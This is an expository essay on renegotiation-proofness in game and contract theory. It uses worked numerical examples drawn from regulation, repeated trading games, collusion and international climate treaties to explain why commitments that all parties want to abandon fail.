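# Renegotiation-proofness: why commitments that every party wants to abandon fail

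## How a commitment fails when everyone it binds wants out

Renegotiation-proofness is a concept from game theory and contract theory. An agreement is renegotiation-proof if the people who can change it never reach a point where they would all prefer to. Many agreements are not renegotiation-proof because they rely on a threat, such as closing a factory or holding a long strike, that would hurt both sides if carried out. When the time comes, both sides would rather not go through with it. Anyone who can see that in advance has little reason to fear the threat, and so little reason to keep the agreement.

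In this literature, a commitment is an arrangement people make now to fix what someone will do later, even if that person would by then prefer to do something else. Commitments can fail through breach, a change of mind, or joint release. Renegotiation-proofness concerns only joint release.

In a breach, one party breaks a commitment without the others' consent. Schelling (1980, first published 1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, imagines two people who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does. If one pays first, the other has a reason to keep his money. A similar problem arises when a regulator cannot bind itself. Laffont and Tirole (1988) model a regulator that observes a firm's performance and cannot promise to ignore it when setting the next period's terms, for instance because one administration cannot bind its successors. In both cases one party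 has a grievance, and the usual remedies depend on that party suing, retaliating or taking its business elsewhere.

A change of mind can involve only one person. Schelling borrows an example from the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, in which a dieter bets that he will keep to his diet, so eating dessert would cost him money. He adds a smoker who goes on holiday deep in the wilderness without cigarettes.

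Joint release happens when everyone whose consent an agreement requires agrees to drop or soften it. Changing an agreement this way is generally called renegotiation. Lawsuits and revenge can deter a breach, but after a joint release no party has a grievance, so no one would sue or retaliate. No matter how high a contract sets the damages for breach, they don't make joint release less attractive.

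### A filter and a deadline

Suppose a regulator tells a factory to fit a filter to its chimney by a certain date or close. The firm loses 10, in arbitrary units, if it fits the filter and 50 if it closes. The regulator loses 20 if the factory closes, because of lost jobs and angry local politicians, for example. The regulator can also waive the rule and let the plant run without a filter. The firm then loses nothing, the regulator loses 12 because it looks weak and keeps receiving complaints about the smoke, and the people who live nearby lose 30.

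| Outcome | Firm | Regulator | Neighbours | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm fits the filter | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Plant closes | 50 | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| Regulator waives the rule | 0 | 12 | 30 | 42 |

We can solve a problem like this by starting from the last decision and working back. If the deadline has passed and the chimney has no filter, the firm compares 50 with nothing, the regulator compares 20 with 12, and both prefer the waiver, so the regulator grants it. The firm knows this in the months before the deadline, so it ignores the 50, which was the whole point of the rule, and compares spending 10 on a filter with spending nothing. It therefore spends nothing.

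Now suppose the regulator has no power to grant a waiver. The firm compares 10 with 50 and fits the filter, and the regulator and the neighbours lose nothing. The plant stays open in both versions. The outcomes differ because of what would happen after a missed deadline, even though the firm never misses it under the rigid rule. Having the power to waive leaves the regulator 12 worse off, although it only adds an option.

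Economists call the time before a commitment has affected behaviour *ex ante* and the time after it *ex post*. Ex ante, the regulator would choose the rigid rule (0 against 12). Ex post, it would choose the waiver (12 against 20). Its preferences have not changed, but the deadline for fitting the filter has passed, so the threat of closure can no longer serve its only purpose, which was to get the filter fitted on time.

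The firm decides against the filter months before the waiver comes, so the commitment has already failed by the time anyone proposes to relax it. A regulator who foresees this may never announce the rule, which leaves no waiver on file and no other trace of the failure. Boukouras's general principle is that a contract that cannot survive renegotiation is not credible to begin with. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) splits the idea into two assumptions. Players cannot credibly promise to destroy a large part of what they share just to create incentives, and they will move to a better outcome once there is enough to gain from it. The first assumption rules out a credible threat to close a working plant, because closing it would destroy value that the regulator and the firm share.

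Raising the penalty does not help on these numbers. If closure cost the firm 500, the firm would want the waiver more, but the regulator would still be comparing its own cost of 20 from closure with 12 from the waiver. It would help if the regulator counted a little over a quarter of the neighbours' loss as its own. That would add more than 8 to the waiver's cost of 12, so the regulator would prefer to close the plant. The firm would expect this, so the regulator would never have to do it. But a regulator that cared equally about everyone, including the firm, would still grant the waiver, because closure costs the three of them 70 in total and the waiver costs 42.

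The threat of closure can still work if the firm is unsure whether the regulator will back down. If the firm puts the chance of closure at one in five, missing the deadline costs it 10 on average, the same as the filter, and at any higher chance it fits the filter. The size of the penalty then matters again, because with a penalty of 500 the firm breaks even at a chance of one in fifty. But a firm that knows the regulator's costs has no reason to doubt that the regulator will back down.

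Schelling suggests dividing a large threat into a series of smaller ones. His example is a donor's threat to end foreign aid, which the recipient may not believe because carrying it out would so plainly hurt both sides. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe. The donor also has a reason to carry out the early cuts, because they teach the recipient to expect later ones. That reason is missing in the filter example, which has only one deadline and one penalty.

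The example also assumes that the waiver is free. If the regulator could sell it, the two sides would have 58 to divide (the 50 the firm saves and the 8 the regulator saves), and an equal split would mean a fee of 21. A firm expecting to pay 21 for a waiver would rather pay 10 for the filter. Renegotiation therefore wrecks the rule only when the party that misbehaved can expect to end up better off than if it had complied. Public regulators mostly cannot charge whatever a firm would pay for an exemption, which is one reason to think the free waiver is more realistic.

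Gersbach and Glazer, in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, analyse a problem with the same structure. Environmental rules often work only if firms first make an irreversible investment that lowers the cost of complying, and a firm can force the regulator to void the rule by refusing to invest. They find that tradeable permits can overcome this problem, while an emissions tax alone may not. With permits, there is an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour from which no one gains by departing alone) in which every firm invests and the government keeps the rule, even if no permits are traded. Presumably this works because a firm without a filter can buy permits instead, so the regulator no longer has to choose between granting a waiver and closing the plant.

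### Parties and outsiders

The firm and the regulator are the *parties* to the filter rule, and they can change it if both agree. The neighbours are *outsiders*, whom the rule affects but who have no say in changing it. Economists call a change a *Pareto improvement* if it makes at least one person better off and no one worse off, but when they discuss renegotiation they tend to count only the parties. By that count, swapping closure for the waiver is a strict improvement, since the firm and the regulator both gain. Counting the neighbours as well, it is not a Pareto improvement, because it leaves them worse off.

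Suppose two business partners agree that whichever of them neglects the firm will forfeit his half of it. They want the clause for their own benefit, to keep them both working. If forfeiture would ruin the business, they will drop the clause when one of them slacks, and because both know this, the clause won't deter neglect. That failure hurts the partners themselves, so before anyone has slacked they both have a reason to look for a better clause or a way to make this one binding.

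When a commitment is meant to protect outsiders, the parties have less reason to look for a way to make it hold. In the filter example, the firm does best when the rule fails, losing 0 rather than 10. The neighbours bear 30 of the total loss of 42, but they have no control over whether the regulator locks itself in. Of the parties, only the regulator would want, ex ante, to do so, and it would save just 12. It might not bother if it could be sure of leaving the embarrassment to a successor.

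### Who holds the power of release

The idea that a person can gain by giving up options owes most to Schelling. In bargaining, he writes, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Most importantly for renegotiation, he adds that binding oneself is of no use if someone can be persuaded to undo the commitment.

Schelling (1956) illustrates this with a house sale in *An Essay on Bargaining*. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to get it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. At a price of $19,000, the house would now cost him $24,000, so he would refuse, and the seller knows this. The seller apparently has to take $16,000 or keep the house.

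But the seller can find the third person. If the house sells for $16,000, the bet pays that person nothing. So the seller offers him a modest sum, say $100, to release the buyer from the bet, and threatens to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. The third person has no reason to refuse. Once he agrees, the buyer will again pay up to $20,000, and has lost his advantage without changing his mind. Schelling argues that the bet created only a possible transfer of money between people, which they can agree to cancel if everyone with an interest can negotiate together. By betting, the buyer mostly moved the negotiation to another person, in the hope that this person would be harder to reach or persuade.

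He lists ways to fulfil that hope. The buyer could bet with so many people that rounding them all up would cost too much. The third person could be far away. Or an institution could hold such claims as a business and depend on "a reputation for never renegotiating", so that no single offer would be worth taking. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) study the question formally in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*. They start from the known result that a contract with a third party can serve as a commitment if no one can renegotiate it, and ask which outcomes such contracts can still support when the parties can renegotiate and one of them does not observe everything that happens.

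Suppose a waiver in the filter example also needed the neighbours' signature. They would want at least 30 for it, and the firm, facing closure at 50, would pay and get the waiver. But even if the regulator contributed the 8 that it saves, the firm would have to pay at least 22, so it would have done better to buy the filter. The man who took the house buyer's bet sold his consent cheaply because a sale at $16,000 left him with nothing either way. The neighbours would not, because the waiver harms them. Their veto therefore protects the rule even though they would be willing to sell their consent.

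Schelling makes a similar point about promises, which he defines as commitments that the recipient can enforce or release as he chooses. A promise therefore protects well against breach, but it doesn't stop both parties from agreeing to drop it. Schelling says it is essential to a bargaining threat that the adversary *not* have the power to release the commitment. He also notes that once a threat has failed to deter, it has no purpose, and both sides have an interest in undoing it, though they may quarrel over how. The filter regulator is in this position. The firm has used the commitment tactic against it by letting the deadline pass. This leaves the regulator with what lawyers call the last clear chance to prevent the damage, and the regulator takes it.

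The surest protection is to make release from the commitment physically impossible. Schelling suggests that two countries that want to agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to destroy its usefulness. A driver going too fast to stop cannot yield, no matter who asks. For the factory, the equivalent would be a furnace that cannot run without its filter, so that the regulator could not let it run unfiltered.

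Such a lock also blocks waivers that would lower the total cost. Suppose the filter turned out to cost 60 instead of 10. A firm with no hope of a waiver would close, at a total cost of 70, when a waiver would have cost the three parties 42 between them. If the filter cost 45, the firm would fit it, and the three would together lose 3 more than under a waiver. People who cannot foresee what compliance will cost have a decent argument for keeping some way out, but the same way out often makes the rule fail when the filter costs only 10.

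Few commitments can be made irreversible by physically destroying something. Most rules, contracts and treaties are words that their makers can rewrite, so whether they hold depends on what stops the parties from releasing each other once they all want out.

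## Two parties that deal repeatedly: which punishments they would carry out

Two people who expect to keep dealing with each other can often do without a contract, because each can threaten to treat the other badly later if the other cheats now. No court enforces such a threat, so it works only if the two of them would carry it out.

Two traders exchange goods every month, and each can send good stock or rubbish. If both send good stock, each gains 2. If both send rubbish, each gains 1. If one sends rubbish and the other sends good stock, the cheat gains 3 and the other gains nothing. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, a trader earns 1 more this month by sending rubbish, yet both do better if they both send good stock than if they both send rubbish. Ray's lecture notes, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2006), include a game with these payoffs as an exercise.

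Suppose the traders agree that if either ever cheats, both will send rubbish for ever after. A cheat then gains 1 this month and loses 1 in every later month. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of a gain of 1 next month. Losing 1 in every later month is equivalent to losing δ/(1−δ) today, which is at least 1 if δ is at least 1/2, so traders who are that patient gain nothing by cheating. Once the punishment has begun, neither trader gains by abandoning it alone, because sending good stock to someone who sends rubbish earns 0 instead of 1. For traders this patient, the strategies therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that at every point the game could reach, no one gains by departing from them alone.

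After someone cheats, the punishment gives the traders 1 each a month, but they could agree to drop it and get 2 each. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that the traders would carry out the threat if they could talk. The cheat would suggest overlooking the matter, and the victim could hardly answer that cooperation is impossible, since both cooperated a month ago in the belief that it was possible. As with the filter and the waiver, a trader who foresees this has no reason to fear the threat.

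### The weak test and the strong test

Farrell and Maskin formalize this doubt. A *continuation* is the play and payoffs that a strategy prescribes from a given point onward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if none of its continuations is strictly better for both players than another. The threat of permanent rubbish does not qualify, because it contains one continuation worth 2 each and another worth 1 each, and after a cheat both traders would prefer the one worth 2. The definition rules out only strict gains for both players because a player who gains nothing from a change has no particular reason to agree to it.

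The weak test is easy to pass because it only compares a plan's continuations with each other. Two traders who send each other rubbish from the first day pass it, since their plan has only one continuation. Farrell and Maskin therefore add a harder test. A weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is *strongly renegotiation-proof* if none of its continuations is strictly worse for both players than a continuation of another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Permanent rubbish fails this test if another plan that passes the weak test gives each trader more than 1.

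In some games no equilibrium passes the strong test. Farrell and Maskin also concede that the test may be too strict, because the rival plan that disqualifies an equilibrium might not itself be credible. Bernheim and Ray (1989), who arrived at the weak test independently and called it internal consistency, tried a different repair. According to Farrell and Maskin, they keep a set of equilibria if it dominates, directly or through a chain of other sets, every set that dominates it. Such a set always exists, but this is a fairly weak reason to keep it when a rival set could be defended in the same way.

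Pearce (1987) drops the comparison within the plan and allows one continuation to be worse for both players than another. He rules out a continuation that is worse for both than even the worst one in some alternative self-sustaining set.

### A punishment the victim prefers to forgiveness

The traders do have a plan that passes both of Farrell and Maskin's tests. After one of them cheats, he sends good stock for one month while the victim sends rubbish, and then both go back to sending good stock. If he refuses, he must do so the following month instead. The table gives the cheat's gains.

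| What the trader does | This month | Next month | Every later month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cheats | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cheats, then makes amends | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Has cheated, makes amends now | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Has cheated, makes amends a month late | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Cheating brings 1 more this month and 2 less next month than never cheating. Putting off the amends involves the same tradeoff. Neither is worth doing if 2δ is at least 1, so the plan works for any discount factor δ of 1/2 or more.

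The victim earns 3 in the month of amends and would earn only 2 by forgiving, so she won't want to forgive. The cheat would rather skip the month, but he needs her consent. The plan passes the weak test because no continuation of it is better for both traders than another. It also passes the strong test because no mixture of the four possible outcomes would make both better off than a month of amends followed by cooperation.

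These traders can sustain cooperation at the same discount factors whether or not they can renegotiate. A trader who always sends rubbish earns at least 1 a month, so permanent rubbish is the worst punishment anyone could inflict on him, and even that threat sustains cooperation only if the discount factor is at least 1/2. In a short reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) credit van Damme (1989) with showing that cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma survives renegotiation at exactly the discount factors that sustain it without renegotiation, contrary to a claim in early versions of their notes.

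They also prove a general version. Patient players can sustain a given pair of average payoffs if, for each player who might offend, there is a pair of actions that holds the offender below his agreed payoff even if he responds as well as he can, and gives the punisher at least her agreed payoff. For the traders, an offender facing rubbish can get at most 1, less than the agreed 2, and the punisher gets 3.

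A punishment can also work if the punisher loses nothing by carrying it out. Ray describes a lender who can dictate whether the borrower puts the money into a good project or a bad one. The lender earns the same interest on both, so he loses nothing by forcing a defaulter into the bad one. Suppose default costs the borrower a fixed 110, interest is 10%, and the good project earns the borrower 65% against 10% for the bad one. In the final month, the borrower will repay a loan of up to 100. A month earlier, the threat of the bad project on that last loan adds 55 to the cost of default, so the lender can safely lend 150. With three months to go, the lender can safely lend 225.

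Now suppose the bad project cannot absorb more than 200. With four months to go, the lender would like to threaten a defaulter with worse terms in the following month. But worse terms would mean lending less than 225 that month, which would cost the lender interest too. Both parties would then agree to drop the threat, so the loan with four months to go falls back to 100. In a longer relationship, the loans repeatedly build up and collapse, even though nobody has defaulted or changed his mind. They collapse because, once they are large enough, the lender can't punish a default without losing interest.

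### How much cooperation survives

The traders' payoffs happen to allow a punishment that hurts the cheat and spares the victim. Many other pairs have no such punishment, or have one that works only for some agreements.

Farrell and Maskin analyze two firms that collude to share a monopoly profit. Without renegotiation, patient firms could sustain any split that left each with something. When the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a suitable punishment has the offender produce nothing for a while as the victim supplies the market. But if the offender's normal share is small, the victim has to flood the market to keep him from profiting by coming back early, which reduces her own profit. The weak test therefore requires each firm to have more than a ninth of the profit. For the strong test the figure is a quarter.

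Firms that compete on price find it harder to sustain an agreement. If the victim charges a fixed price that earns her a profit, the offender can charge slightly less and take that profit. The victim can avoid this problem only by choosing her price at random, and even then each firm needs almost a third of the profit for the agreement to pass the weak test. When the firms are patient, no agreement passes the strong test.

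In one of their games, a version of stone, scissors, paper, the players cannot sustain cooperation. The winner gets 1, and a player who loses or ties gets 0. The players would like to avoid ties and average 1/2 each. But whatever a punisher does, the offender can find a reply that earns at least as much as the punisher is earning. The only weakly renegotiation-proof outcome is to choose at random every time, which gives each player an average of 1/3.

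*Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) shows that this game is a rare exception. In almost every two-player game with finitely many actions, sufficiently patient players have at least one weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium that is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no change would help one player without hurting the other. The exceptions disappear if the payoffs shift slightly. But the theorem guarantees only that one efficient agreement exists. That agreement may divide the gains very unequally, and the punishments behind it may still be wasteful.

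It also depends on players seeing the probabilities with which their opponents randomise, not just the actions that result. *Contestable Norms* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2018) gives an example in which, without this assumption, no efficient weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium exists and the only one left repeats an inefficient outcome. A player who randomises in private must be indifferent between the actions she might take, so the play that follows each action must differ, and some of these continuations may be better for both players than others.

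Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a counterexample to a step in Farrell and Maskin's proof of the general theorem and supplied a correct proof under slightly more demanding conditions. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2026) explains that the original theorem required only that the punisher do no worse than under the agreement, while the corrected version requires her to do strictly better in at least one of the two punishments. The difficulty arises only in games with average payoffs that the players cannot reach by randomising independently. The traders' plan is safe on both counts, since a single pair of actions yields 2 each and the punisher earns 3 rather than 2. Evans and Maskin's proof relies on the theorem as originally stated, so that step is worth checking before using their result.

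Kivinen and Kuzmics also describe a case in which renegotiation does serious damage. An expert has information that a decision-maker needs, but their aims differ somewhat. The expert might be a long-serving official advising a politician who cannot replace him. A new question comes up each month, and the truth comes out afterwards. If they dealt with each other only once, the official would shade his advice. When they deal repeatedly, the politician could threaten never to listen again after a single lie, and a patient official would then always tell the truth. But ignoring the official for ever would hurt the politician too, so he would want to give the official another chance.

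The traders escaped this problem by rewarding the victim. The politician cannot use this solution if the agreement already gives him his best possible outcome, in which the official always tells the truth and the politician acts on it as he sees fit. Any punishment would have to leave the politician at least as well off, so both would have to keep behaving the same way. But if the politician keeps acting as he sees fit on whatever he is told, the official gains by lying. So however patient the two are, the politician cannot get his best outcome, or anything very close to it, in a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. He has to compromise, for example by choosing something between what he wants and what the official wants while the official tells the truth. He can then threaten to stop compromising if the official lies, and he would be glad to carry out that threat. In a standard version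 of the game, the politician does worse the more biased the official is, whereas without renegotiation the bias does not affect the best he can get.

### Bargaining after someone has cheated

So far the victim has considered only what she would get from now on. People who have just been cheated often do not behave like that. Farrell and Maskin recognize that history must matter, because no threat could work if the past did not affect how players act. They let history determine which of two continuations the players follow when neither is better for both, but they do not let it hold the players to a continuation that both would rather leave. This is a reasonable place to draw the line, but not the only one.

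One alternative recognizes that forgiving an offence means returning to cooperation that itself depends on punishment. If the victim overlooks this offence, she will presumably overlook the next, so the renewed cooperation is worth little. Before agreeing, she should therefore ask what punishments the new arrangement would need. Safronov and Strulovici describe the criterion of Abreu and Pearce (1991) as comparing the worst continuations of the two equilibria, and Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1993) belongs to the same line of work. Roughly, a player can object to a punishment only if some other plan would support cooperation without ever leaving anyone as badly off.

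The traders' example shows how this differs from the weak test. Suppose δ is 0.8 and payoffs are discounted monthly averages. Permanent rubbish leaves each trader at 1. Two months of rubbish followed by cooperation leave each at 1.64 and still deter cheating, while a single month leaves each at 1.8 and does not. A trader facing permanent rubbish can therefore reasonably object that the threat is far harsher than it needs to be. The objection to two months of rubbish is much weaker. The plan with a month of amends doesn't support it, because that plan leaves the cheat with only 1.6. The lightest punishment that still deters leaves the cheat at 1.75, so the traders might do slightly better by drawing lots between one month and two. On this view, a punishment that hurts both sides can be credible if it is about as mild as it can be while still deterring cheating.

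In *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Safronov (2025) summarises similar, newer work with Strulovici. The players agree on efficient cooperation whenever they can talk, and they use the shortest punishment that still deters cheating. For firms that fix prices, this leaves essentially one way to split the profit, in which each firm's share is proportional to what it could gain by cheating. Oddly, someone who contributes to a joint project may prefer not to lower their own costs, because that would reduce their temptation to shirk and so their share. Safronov notes that in a prisoner's dilemma renegotiation "has no bite", for the reason the traders illustrate.

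Another way to give the past more weight is to let either player insist at any time on returning to the original agreement, as DeMarzo (1988) and Asheim (1989) do in Farrell and Maskin's description. In Asheim's version, if the offender asks to be forgiven, the victim can pretend to agree, cheat the offender in turn, and then demand a return to the original terms, under which neither player is punished for having cheated. The offender expects this and so does not ask.

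#### Punishing whoever proposes it

These tests compare outcomes on the assumption that the players will reach the better one, and none of them models the negotiation itself. Safronov and Strulovici add an explicit stage to each round in which one player may propose a new plan and the other may accept or refuse. If the other accepts, both must follow the plan. The outcome then depends on what happens after a refusal.

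In their example two coworkers, Ann and Bob, are stuck in a routine worth 0.5 to each. Ann could propose full cooperation, worth 1 to each, but both understand that if Bob refuses, they will move to an arrangement that gives him 2 and Ann nothing. Bob would therefore refuse, so Ann never asks, and Bob never asks for the same reason. The routine lasts even though both know of something better and nothing stops them from talking. An earlier version of the paper, *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2014), compares this to bribery, where a person who refuses a bribe and exposes it may be rewarded and the person who offered it punished.

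The same device can make the threat that failed at the start of this section work. Suppose the traders are sending each other rubbish after a cheat, and one proposes going back to 2 each. If the other refuses, they could alternate between months in which both send good stock and months in which only the proposer does. The refuser then averages about 2.5, more than the 2 he was offered, and the proposer averages about 1, which is no better than before. So neither proposes going back. They would not both want to abandon the alternating plan either, since no other plan is better for both. Safronov and Strulovici find that when players are patient and have frequent chances to propose, they can sustain any payoffs that give each player more than he would get in the other's favourite outcome, counting only outcomes that give each player at least what he could secure alone. For the traders that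 floor is 1, so they can sustain almost any punishment, however wasteful. If the players' interests coincide completely, they can sustain only the efficient outcome.

Of the results here, this one is the most encouraging for anyone who wants a mutually painful threat to hold. It also offers the least hope that people can talk their way out of a bad arrangement. Safronov and Strulovici point out that outsiders may prefer the bad arrangement. For example, customers benefit when members of a cartel cannot safely propose a truce in a price war. I would put less weight on the result as a description of two people talking in private, because it requires the person who hears a proposal to stop to treat it as an offence, and the person who makes it to expect that reaction.

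In Miller and Watson's *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, the players bargain at the start of every period and can pay each other money. If they fail to agree, they follow a fallback that depends on what happened in earlier periods but not on who proposed what. If they agree, they choose the best joint outcome available and split the gain over the fallback according to fixed bargaining weights. Nobody is punished for proposing a change, so the players never stay in a bad arrangement that they could bargain their way out of. But an offender can pay to escape a punishment, and the price depends on his bargaining weight.

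The same argument applies to the traders, with the month of amends as the fallback. That month is worth 3 to them together and a month of cooperation is worth 4, so they gain 1 by forgiving the cheating. If they split the gain equally, the cheat pays the victim 1.5 and they cooperate at once. Cheating then gains him 1 this month and loses him 1.5 next month, so deterring it takes a discount factor of at least 2/3 instead of 1/2. If he can claim four-fifths of the gain, he pays only 1.2 and the threshold rises to 5/6. If he can claim all of it, he pays 1, and no discount factor below 1 will deter him.

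No single sale of forgiveness leaves the victim worse off, but if the other trader is a strong enough bargainer, the sales together destroy the cooperation that benefited both. Miller and Watson find more generally that the division of bargaining power can greatly change how much two players earn together. In Safronov and Strulovici's model, players can instead use money to fine whoever proposes a change and reward whoever refuses it, which helps keep wasteful arrangements in place. The two models differ on whether people hold a rejected peace offer against the person who made it, and that probably varies from one pair to another.

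## Agreements among many parties: how many should punish a defector

The traders could punish a cheat by sending rubbish to that cheat alone. Countries that agree to cut pollution cannot single out a cheat this way, because they share one atmosphere. A country that resumes polluting to punish another also dirties its own air and that of every country that kept to the agreement. The more countries join the punishment, the more pollution they suffer, and the more they gain by calling off the punishment. Much of the work on renegotiation in large groups therefore concerns environmental treaties, which no court can enforce and which diplomats can always reopen.

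### Ten countries and one atmosphere

Suppose ten countries decide every year whether to cut their emissions. A cut costs the country making it 3.5 and gives all ten countries, including that one, a benefit of 1 each. Whatever the others do, a country gains 2.5 this year by skipping its cut. If all ten cut, each gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, and if none do, each gets nothing. The discount factor is 0.9.

After a defection, the ten countries could adapt the traders' month of amends by having the defector cut alone for a year while the other nine stop. Or only three of the nine could stop while the defector and the other six keep cutting. The table gives each country's payoff in the year after the defection.

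| Response | Each country that stops | Defector | Each other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone forgives | none stop | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Three stop for a year | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| All nine stop for a year | 1 | −2.5 | none left |

Suppose ten parties agree to contribute to a shared project every year. Each contribution gives every party 1 and takes 3.5 from the contributor, so each party gets 6.5 when all ten contribute. A party that skips a year gains 2.5. To punish it, some of the others are supposed to stop contributing the next year while the defector contributes. If all nine are supposed to stop, each would get 1 instead of 6.5, so they and the defector would all rather forgive, and the threat is empty. If only three are supposed to stop, each of them gets 7, compared with 6.5 if they forgive, so they refuse to forgive. The defector then loses 3 next year. With a 10% yearly discount,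 that loss is worth 2.7 today, which exceeds the 2.5 it gained.

In general, suppose a cut costs c and brings each country b, and k countries punish a defector by not cutting for one year. The defector gains c − b now and loses kb a year later, which is worth δkb today, so the threat deters if δkb is at least c − b. Among n countries, a punisher gets b(n − k) and would get bn − c by forgiving, so it has no reason to forgive if kb is at most c. Both conditions hold when k is between (c − b)/(δb) and c/b. Here those limits are 2.8 and 3.5, so only three punishers will work. With two, the defector would lose only 1.8 in today's terms, which is too little to deter it. With four, each punisher would get 6 and would prefer to forgive.

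The condition doesn't depend on the number of countries, so three punishers would still be enough among 200 countries with the same costs and benefits. Each would get 197 by punishing, instead of 196.5. But sometimes no number of punishers works. If a cut cost 3.9, k would have to lie between 3.2 and 3.9, and there is no whole number in that range.

### Why Barrett's treaties stay small

Political scientists had long held, following Mancur Olson, that only small groups can sustain cooperation without an enforcer. Repeated-game theory seemed to contradict them, because patient players can sustain cooperation in a group of any size if they all threaten never to cooperate again after a defection. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, reconciles the two by requiring that countries not want to renegotiate. He had applied the idea to treaties in 1994, and later published the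 1998 paper as *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1999).

He uses a rule called Getting-Even, under which a country cuts unless it has defected less often than at least one other country. After a single defection, every other country stops cutting until the defector has cut alone for a year. When countries that cut and countries that do not benefit equally from each cut, full cooperation survives renegotiation only if there are at most 1 + c/b countries. With the costs above, the limit is four. Four cooperating countries get 0.5 each, while three punishing a defector get 1 each, so they prefer to punish. With a fifth country, each gets 1.5 from cooperating and the punishers still get only 1, so they would forgive the defector.

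When a cut costs more, more countries can cooperate, but each gains less from doing so. In one of Barrett's examples, a cut costs the country making it 149 and benefits every country by 1, and up to 150 countries can cooperate. If all 150 do, each spends 149 and receives 150, a net gain of 1. He concludes that a treaty can sustain cooperation among nearly all the world's countries only when they have little to gain from it.

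Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, fits the theory even though nearly every country joined it. Banning the chemicals was so worthwhile that every industrial country would have done it alone, so the treaty added little. It still had to attract poorer countries and stop production from moving to non-members, and it relied on trade sanctions to do both. Trade sanctions also avoid the difficulty with the atmosphere, because a country can restrict trade with a non-member without releasing any of the chemicals itself.

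Barrett also considers countries that always honour the treaties they sign but are free not to sign. In the ten-country example, four would sign. If one of them withdrew, the remaining three would lose 0.5 each by cutting, so they would stop, and the country that withdrew would lose the 0.5 it gained as a member. The six outsiders have no reason to join, since each gets 4 without cutting and a fifth signatory would get only 1.5. Assuming perfect compliance therefore does not enlarge the treaty. If the threat that the others will stop cutting is enough to keep a country from leaving, it is also enough to keep a member from cheating, because cheating does the others no more harm than leaving.

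#### Whose consent counts

Barrett considered letting fewer countries punish, but rejected the idea in an appendix. In the ten-country example, the six countries that neither defect nor punish get 3.5 during the punishment instead of 6.5. This violates Barrett's requirement that every country other than the defector do at least as well under the punishment as under forgiveness. The punishment still passes Farrell and Maskin's weak test, because it is enough that the three punishers would lose by forgiving.

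I think the weak test describes sovereign states better, as long as they cannot pay each other. Forgiveness requires the three punishers to resume their cuts, and the other seven countries cannot make them. But Barrett also considers payments, and his objection is harder to answer there. The nine countries other than the defector get 42 in total during the punishment and would get 58.5 by forgiving. Each punisher needs only a little over 0.5 to agree to forgive, so the defector could buy forgiveness from all three for about 1.5. Discounted back a year to when it defects, that payment costs it 1.35, well short of the 2.5 it gains by defecting. The six bystanders would gladly contribute, since each gains 3 when the punishment ends. To deter defection, the punishers would have to insist on nearly 2.8 in total from the defector itself.

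### Replies to Barrett

The later models mostly keep the weak form of Barrett's requirement that nobody should want to renegotiate, but change who punishes or how. Asheim, Froyn and colleagues (2006), in *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control*, divide the world into two regions, each with its own treaty. Each country either cuts emissions or does not, and only countries in the defector's own region punish. With the costs above, each region could then hold four members, so eight countries would cut instead of four. Three countries would still punish a defector, and the other region would keep cutting throughout. Fujita and Takashima (2016), in *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements*, report that two regional treaties can at least double participation in this model, but that this does not hold if the treaties are asymmetric.

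Froyn and Hovi (2008), in *A climate agreement with full participation*, drop the regions and limit how many countries may punish. They call the rule Penance-m, where m is the number of punishers, and the three-country punishment above is an example. They show that all countries can take part and make the efficient cuts. Barrett (2002) had earlier sought full participation by having each country cut less than would be efficient. Asheim and Holtsmark (2009), in *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation*, extend Penance-m to countries that can choose any level of emissions. They prove that an efficient treaty is always possible if the discount factor is high enough, so countries need not choose between a narrow treaty with deep cuts and a broad one with shallow cuts. Their punishments pass the weak test, which leaves open whether the bystanders could pay the punishers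 to stop.

*Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game* (Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou, 2011) avoids this problem by keeping the total cut constant. A country that falls short must do more the next year, and the others do correspondingly less. Each country's new obligation is its target plus a fixed factor times its own shortfall minus the average shortfall, with the subtraction done before the multiplication.

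Suppose ten countries must each cut 10 tonnes, the best total is 100, and one country cuts only 5. The average shortfall is 0.5 tonnes. With a factor of 1.2, the defector owes 10 + 1.2 × 4.5 = 15.4 tonnes the next year and each of the others owes 10 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 9.4, so the total is still 100. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that fell short owed an extra 1.3 times its shortfall and nobody else's obligation changed. Here that would raise the total to 106.5, more than is worth cutting, so all ten would have a reason to reduce it.

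Since the total is already optimal, no change can make everyone better off, and every country except the defector prefers the punishment to forgiveness. Forgiveness creates no surplus, so the defector could not compensate the others for it and still gain. Heitzig and colleagues prove that the rule is strongly renegotiation-proof and that no country or group of countries can gain by departing from it. If all countries benefit equally, any factor above 1/δ, about 1.11 here, is enough. The rule works for any agreed division of the total, but it does not help countries agree on one.

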